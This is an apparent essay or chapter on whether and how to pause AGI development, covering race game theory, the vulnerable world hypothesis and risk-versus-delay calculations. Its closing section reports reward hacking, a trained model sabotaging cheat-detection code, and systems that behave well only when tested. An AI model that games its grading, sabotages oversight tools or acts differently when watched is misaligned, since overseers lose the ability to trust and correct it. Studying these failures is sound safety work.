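AI developers read the same papers and test their models in similar ways, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, that real actors will have overlapping information. If half of the variance in each actor's error is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of five acts falls from 58% to about 41%, and for twenty actors it falls from 97% to about 65%. This weakens the curse, but it also makes pooling estimates less effective. Pooling five estimates would now leave a 10% chance of a mistake instead of 1%, because discussion cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

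Developers also stand to gain privately, which the model rules out. If the prospect of profit leads each of five companies to act whenever its estimate is above −0.5, the chance that someone launches the harmful project rises from 58% to 84%. Advising such a company to reason more carefully won't help, since it may already understand that its interests differ from the world's.

Another difference is that nobody builds AGI in a single act. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, raised this kind of objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepts the argument but thinks society often manages the curse without anyone noticing. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs likewise pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and society benefits from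 the few that work.

Like drug development, AGI development has stages, and a company can stop between them. But AI developers have so far mostly judged their own tests, while a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells anything. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

Critics have also argued that acting alone usually turns out well. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. They suggest that people may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would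 have brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but a weaker one to restraint on AGI. If Semmelweis had been wrong, his colleagues could have returned to their old habits. Petrov acted alone to avoid doing something irreversible. The relevant cases would be gambles that nobody could undo, and a lost gamble with humanity's survival would leave no one to record it.

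### When one party can block

The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same with the sign changed. If five states can each veto a treaty whose true value is +1, and their errors are like those in the table, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it.

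A halt can therefore suffer from the curse twice, because one state can keep the treaty from taking effect and one developer can later break it. A treaty that doesn't require unanimous consent avoids the first problem but leaves the holdouts free to build AGI. The curse can also cause too much restraint. If any one of many regulators could forbid a new model, together they would forbid too many, including some safe and useful ones.

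### A race between teams

The basic model of the curse leaves out the fact that AI developers care who launches the project. Some say they are building AGI partly so that someone worse doesn't build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how this rivalry affects safety.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't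 care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The easiest case to work out is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

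- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* on average, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- Its own AI becomes more likely to fail. This matters only if it wins, so the loss is *ε*/*n*.

The two are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

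If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is just low enough that the second team has no incentive to undercut it.

With *µ* set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

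| Teams | Enmity | No team's capability is known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when the teams know nothing about their positions. Two such teams have little reason to cut safety, since a small cut would probably not change who wins. A team that knows it is weak does have a reason, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

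In all of these equilibria the most capable team wins, as it would if every team chose complete safety. A rule that forced every team to be safe would therefore remove the risk of disaster they accept without changing any team's chance of winning. This is probably the model's best argument for binding everyone, but it depends on teams being able to achieve complete safety by going slower. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is possible with today's methods. If they are right, the only safe rule is one that stops every team from finishing.

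Rivalry may also distort which risks people consider acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind, and that even responsible actors will probably disagree about what is safe. Those who thought development was safe would then have a competitive reason to proceed.

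### Whether rivals could restrain each other

The 2013 model is a single round in which every team races, so no team can slow down, watch what the others do and respond. Researchers have since studied when companies that can do this would hold back without a government forcing them to.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 100 to a company and that two companies get 60 each if they both hold back. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, the other gets nothing. If racing also carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out every payoff, racing alone is worth 80 and racing together is worth 40 each. Both companies will then race, even though both would prefer the 60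 they would get if they both held back.

If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, racing while the other company holds back is worth only 50. Each company would now rather hold back, provided it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it races too, because racing is then worth 25 and holding back is worth nothing. The problem is now trust, and an agreement that lets each company check the other's compliance might be enough to solve it.

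*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model on similar grounds. It argues that people underrate the dangers of racing and may overrate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, has sliders that let readers set their own probability of doom. This is sensible because people who agree about the incentives but not about that probability can disagree about which game the companies are playing.

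The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyze a version that unfolds over time. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Meanwhile the level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed rate *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can advance. Once the leading firm goes above the safe level, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if the firms raced:

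- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint remains stable, but racing regardless of the circumstances does not.

In one example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better if both held back. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing, so it races. The difference is only about 1.5%, which suggests that a modest incentive could sometimes change the outcome.

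The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Most people would lose much more than that in a disaster, so firms may rationally accept some levels of risk that the public would not. At those levels, better communication between firms wouldn't produce restraint, and a government would have to impose it.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information to that of the 2013 model. In their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a long one lets a firm that cheats gain a large lead before anyone responds. The two results are compatible. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can respond only by taking risks. In the newer one, they learn whether their rivals have kept to a slower pace and can respond in kind. The newer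 result seems more relevant to a negotiated slowdown, which would give the parties a chance to respond.

Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related model where a firm that stops can't start again. It shows that faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, since waiting then has less of a downside. If detection gets fast enough, this temptation disappears. Both firms also race until disaster strikes when each thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop.

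### More companies, and companies that hold back alone

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually increases the danger. The main exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is then unlikely to be a weak one that gambled. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the chance that AGI is catastrophic when it comes. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore think that mergers could sometimes reduce the risk, although fewer and larger companies would concentrate power further.

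In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the effect of competition by modeling three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing all three used to make AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

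These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The benefit of delay also rests largely on the assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, going slower could prolong the exposure to dangerous systems.

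The model's comparisons between policies are more informative than its percentages. When one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

Gan also finds that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every company published its advances immediately, because none could get ahead. He points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Anyone else can read it too, which would be a serious drawback if the advances let small groups build something dangerous.

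All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race that lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each additional round. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, much like the weak teams in the 2013 model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that AI models playing a similar game behaved more extremely than people. In that game, each unsafe choice added to the risk of a setback, but the setback could hit only the winner. Such experiments capture the temptation to cut corners, but players who are risking only their own score may behave differently from people who are risking everyone's lives.

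### If anyone could do it

Agreements between a few companies would be of little use if thousands of people could build a catastrophic system. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers what would happen if a technology let any small group cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

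His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew beforehand that bombs would be so difficult to build. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the knowledge, but physicists would keep rediscovering it. Before long, somebody would destroy a city this way, and then others would too.

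Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

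Deterrence works on people who don't want to be punished. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them had the means to destroy a city, even certain punishment would not prevent a catastrophe. With AGI, a penalty for causing a disaster would also fail to deter builders who believe their system is safe. The law could still threaten to punish anyone who builds such a system at all, but this would deter them only if the authorities could find out about it.

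Building frontier AI takes enormous data centers, so it is not yet a technology of this kind. It more closely resembles another of Bostrom's examples, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something extremely dangerous. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. People who want to halt AGI see today's companies and governments in much the same position. An agreement among these few actors could resolve the situation without surveillance of everyone else.

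### The remedies and the risk of tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He rejects stopping all technological progress because he thinks it is unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he thinks people should hold back especially dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Halting AGI development while letting other research continue would fit this advice, though he warns that delay won't solve the problem permanently if a technology stays much easier to use for destruction than to defend against.

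He also has little hope of changing people's motives. Halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies a single such person would be enough.

That leaves much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global government. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. A global authority would deal with states that refused to monitor their citizens or wanted the dangerous technology for themselves.

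Bostrom acknowledges the objection that this could lead to tyranny. Surveillance could help a despot prevent rebellion, or a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that something better was possible. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth this risk. Since a new threat might leave only days to respond, he suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. But he also quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

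AI strengthens this objection because, as with coups, it would reduce the need for people who might refuse to take part. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, so this kind of remedy might only replace one such risk with another.

Others doubt that the danger is real enough to justify any of this. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else, and warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of such data is a fair reason to doubt that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet, because "easy nukes" would not have shown up in any trend before somebody discovered them.

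In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would identify the dangerous ones in advance. It would let governments monitor a few fields instead of everyone. For AI, the map would have to show how much computing power a catastrophic system needs, which nobody knows.

Bostrom notes that restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats but fails once these are widely available. Advanced AI chips are still scarce, so a halt that began now could focus on data centers and chip factories and intrude little on private life. Hodak's warning about a surveillance state applies more to a halt in force after falling training costs had let small groups build dangerous systems.

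## Calculations that weigh the risk against the cost of waiting

Even a halt that intruded little on private life would delay any benefits AGI could bring. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on how much danger it removes, and partly on how much risk one group may morally impose on people who haven't agreed to it.

Governments already set limits of this kind for other technologies. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, aims to keep an average neighbor's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. It has a matching goal for deaths from cancer. Both are nonbinding policy statements. If other accidents kill about one person in 2,000 each year, the accident goal allows one death a year for every two million neighbors. According to NRC (2000), the agency's advisers also favored a goal of one in 10,000 for the yearly chance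 of damage to a reactor's core, which would not necessarily kill anyone.

Aviation is stricter still. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites a federal limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a passenger would have to fly nonstop for about 12,000 years to face a 10% risk of such a failure.

A 10% chance of extinction is about 200,000 times the yearly goal for nuclear risk. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 200 times the goal. Even people who want to slow AI down propose limits far looser than a nuclear regulator's. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's existential risk at around 1% a month, and admits that this is enormously high. In its example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and strict regulation could reduce that only to about 40% if the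 United States also had to stay ahead of China. The cap therefore reflects what the group thinks is achievable, and nobody has asked the public to agree to it.

The usual reply is that a pause also imposes harm on people without their consent. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He thinks building one is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

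The reply is right that neither choice would have everyone's agreement. But most people think it is worse to kill a stranger than to fail to provide a cure, and voters who came to regret a pause could end it. The comparison with surgery also leaves out that patients decide for themselves. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, but a launch would expose all of them to the risk.

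### A simple calculation

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If AI would end those deaths at once, and only people now alive count, then about 0.75% of them would die because of a one-year delay. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Suppose also that the risk is 10% today and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of whatever risk is left.

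| Year of delay | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Cut, in points | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 9% | 8.1% | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 8.1% | 7.3% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 4 | 7.3% | 6.6% | 0.73 | No |

The reduction in risk justifies three years of delay but falls just short of justifying a fourth. Some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Allowing for them lowers the reduction needed to justify each year to about 0.70 percentage points, which the fourth year just achieves and a fifth would not.

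The answer is much more sensitive to the assumptions. Here is the same rule, with its bar of 0.75 points, after one change at a time:

| Change | Years of delay that pay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7.3% |
| The risk starts at 30% | 14 | 6.9% |
| Research halves the risk every year | 3 | 1.3% |
| A year's delay to AI holds up its cures by only six months | 10 | 3.5% |
| Ten future lives count for each person now alive | 26 | 0.6% |
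| Waiting teaches nothing | 0 | 10% |

Delaying AI does less harm when something else is also holding up the cures it could bring. Bostrom notes that new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. If hospitals and regulators could do part of that work during a pause, for example by preparing to run trials faster, a one-year pause would delay cures by less than a year and lead to less than a year's worth of additional deaths. A long wait for cures does not by itself reduce the harm of delay. If cures always came twenty years after the AI that made them possible, launching that AI a year later would still delay them by a year.

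Future generations matter to the calculation because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would do them very little harm. If there are ten future lives for each present one, the loss from extinction is eleven times as large and the bar falls to 0.07 points. Many philosophers reject counting future lives this way, because people who never exist cannot lose anything. Those who accept it usually count far more than ten future lives for each present one, which would justify even longer delays as long as the delays kept reducing the risk.

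If waiting brings no progress on safety, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Someone who expected no such progress could still support a permanent ban but would have no reason to support a pause.

### Trading risk for longer lives

Bostrom's own models also count only people now alive, a restriction he adopts for the sake of analysis. He begins with the choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, but that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

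The 97% figure does not establish how much risk anyone ought to accept. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the share of people expected to die. The same arithmetic would then favor a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity, because the survivors would live long enough to raise the average lifespan. His later models add risk aversion and priority for the worse off.

They also allow the launch to wait. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

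(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the initial risk is 50%, the formula favors the longest delay when progress in reducing it is moderate. Faster progress makes a long delay unnecessary, and slower progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. But launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. At 10% progress a year, the formula favors launching once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

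The formula gives no delay for a 10% risk and 10% yearly progress, whereas the simple calculation gave three years. Most of the difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, the constant rate that would leave people an average of 40 more years to live. But most deaths come in old age, so his figure overstates deaths during a short pause about threefold. Replacing it with 0.75% gives a delay of almost five years. His figure suits a wait of several decades better, since most of today's adults would grow old in that time.

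If the death rate fell without AGI, fewer people would die during the wait for it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because most people could expect to be alive to benefit. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to want faster progress in specialized medical AI.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow moral view behind the calculation, but thinks it could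 be one component of a better view. That is a reasonable defense of the exercise, but it also means that the paper's short delays are what someone would choose if they gave no weight to future generations.

### Trading risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone in any year it runs. He values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times what that American consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is worth 6% of a year's consumption, so the 10% gain justifies continuing. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and it is best to stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

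As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year. How soon depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%.

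Jones's second model is a one-time choice between using AI, which either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life, and doing without it forever, with growth of 2% a year and lives of 100 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for different improvements.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
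| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is above 1, the benefit from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, and they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, which is why they raise the cutoffs so much. The economic case for taking a large gamble on AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

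The effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI doubles them. The acceptable risk rises in the second case because every future generation would also live longer, so giving up those longer lives forever would be an enormous loss. This isn't an argument against a pause, because almost all of those generations would still get the longer lives if people could launch a safer AI ten years later.

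Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, and he notes that counting it as worse could lower the cutoffs.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pausing. According to an August 2025 correction, the code contained an error, and with the error fixed, the model shows that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a risk of extinction that grows as AI makes people richer. A planner then faces a real trade-off only if risk aversion is around 1 or lower. In some cases, the planner should refuse to build the AI however weak the link between wealth and danger.

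In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. The gamble could be rational because other threats to civilization continue during a delay, and a superintelligence might remove them. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles, which is a reason not to leave the calculation to a few company leaders, even if they share the danger with everyone else.

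### What the extra time is for

The results of these models depend about as much on how quickly waiting makes AI safer as on how dangerous AI is today, and nobody has measured how quickly waiting helps. Some models assume an answer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes that AGI launched without testing is almost certain to be misaligned, and that the chance it is safe rises with the time spent on testing. Someone who thinks testing can't reveal the important failures would reject the second assumption.

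Amodei changed his mind about slowing down partly because of this rate of learning. Using the models of 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks a year of research used to remove very little of the risk and now removes a lot. In the simple calculation, if the risk is 10%, removing a hundredth of it lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to make up for a year of deaths, while removing a third lowers it by 3.3 points, which is easily enough.

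By the same reasoning, next year's models should be even better to study, but Amodei argues against waiting for them because models are also becoming more dangerous. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks developers should slow down when models are advanced enough to be informative but not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. He may be right that this time has come, but his evidence is about how much there is to learn, and he doesn't estimate how much each discovery reduces the risk. He also wants time for public deliberation, which would have been useful in 2023 too.

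People who want much longer delays would use the time differently. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could one day help people build superintelligence safely. That would take decades, and waiting makes sense only if researchers of ordinary ability can't solve the problem with the models they have.

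Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens when regulators don't know how productive safety research is. He separates the danger of running a model, which builds up over time, from the danger of moving to a more capable one, which depends on how far capability advances. Going slower means running dangerous models for more months, while the total advance in capability stays the same. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down therefore increases the total risk. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cuts the share of computing used to make models more capable from 50% to 7.7% would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

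Gan also asks whether a government could promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. As in his model of competing companies, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. He assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. If research is actually less than 57% as productive as that, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, a company could meet them by spending a year on safety alone and then resuming development at its original pace. The chance of catastrophe would then be at most 8%, but customers would get no service from the company until development was complete. These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but they show why a government should find out how much safety research achieves before it promises a date.

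### Pausing early or late

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to be most productive in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers could finally test the system they are worried about and use it to help them. Safety progress would remain fast for about another year and then slow. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when more intelligent AIs can contribute to alignment.

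The length of a late pause could also depend on evidence about the system's safety. Bostrom models a series of safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best policy in this model is to launch soon if the system passes repeatedly and to wait if it fails, which a pause of fixed length doesn't allow. This policy would work badly if a system could recognize the tests and behave well only during them.

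In Gan's scenario, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, an earlier pause is better. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with researchers moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Each month of pausing helps less as development goes on, because the model that people keep running is more dangerous and less of the danger is still ahead. Waiting substantially longer is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings also go out of date. If research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in the tenth month, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

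The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since even Gan's early pause happens at a level of capability that would have seemed very advanced in 2023. Waiting for the ideal moment is also risky in practice. If development continues at full speed in Gan's scenario, half of the total gain in capability comes in the last three months, so a government that planned to stop near the end could easily be too late.

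### Stored-up chips and ideas

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. One is that manufacturers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep finding better methods while nobody trained larger models. Critics of a pause call these unused resources an "overhang". When the pause ended, companies could use them all at once. AI might then advance in a sudden jump, which could be more dangerous than steady progress, and people would have had less chance to get used to weaker systems.

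The overhang could build up quickly. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, so it would have four times as much after a year. If the company then went back to working as it did before, it would do research about twice as fast.

One reply is that companies could devote a smaller share of their computing to capability research after a pause. With four times the computing, a company could follow its original schedule, a year late, by using 12.5% of its computing for capability research instead of 50%, and devote the rest to safety or to customers. This answers the worry about a jump in computing only if somebody enforces the limit after the pause, when every company wants to catch up. Better methods would be harder to ration than chips, but a halt that also covered research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, would leave fewer new methods available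 when it ended.

In Gan's model, catching up quickly after a pause might even reduce the danger. He considers a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario, during which safety research achieves nothing and after which companies go as fast as they can. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 4.7 percentage points, because people spend the extra year with a fairly safe model and then less time running each of the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the risk instead. But Gan assumes that moving to a more capable model is equally dangerous at any speed, and people who worry about an overhang deny this. He accepts that catching up could add to the risk if rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous.

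Companies could also keep using their chips during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would maintain their income and prevent them from training frontier models. It warns that they might generate training data in advance, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

The worst case is a pause that lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware. Bostrom warns that nobody could then govern it. A pause of a year or two would probably end before that point, but an open-ended halt might last that long unless it also slowed the progress in chips and methods that would make this possible.

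## What experiments and incidents show about AI built with good intentions

The calculations about when to launch AGI depend on guesses about how dangerous it is and how quickly research makes it safer. Experiments can't yet measure either, but they can show whether developers who mean well get the behavior they intended. Some of the evidence comes from tests, in which researchers choose the conditions and can change one thing at a time. The rest comes from unplanned incidents, which are harder to interpret but show what happens when nobody is looking for a problem.

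Most of the evidence is about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what the developers intended. For example, a model might write code that recognizes a test and prints the expected answer. Training rewards this behavior whenever the grader doesn't detect it.

### From cheating to wider misbehavior

Cheating on programming tests is a much more serious problem if learning to cheat also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested for this in an experiment published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model began to cheat, it scored worse on all six of the researchers' tests of wider misbehavior. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in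 12% of cases.

The researchers made this failure likely by choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often the failure happens by accident. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the wider misbehavior, although the model went on cheating. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules.

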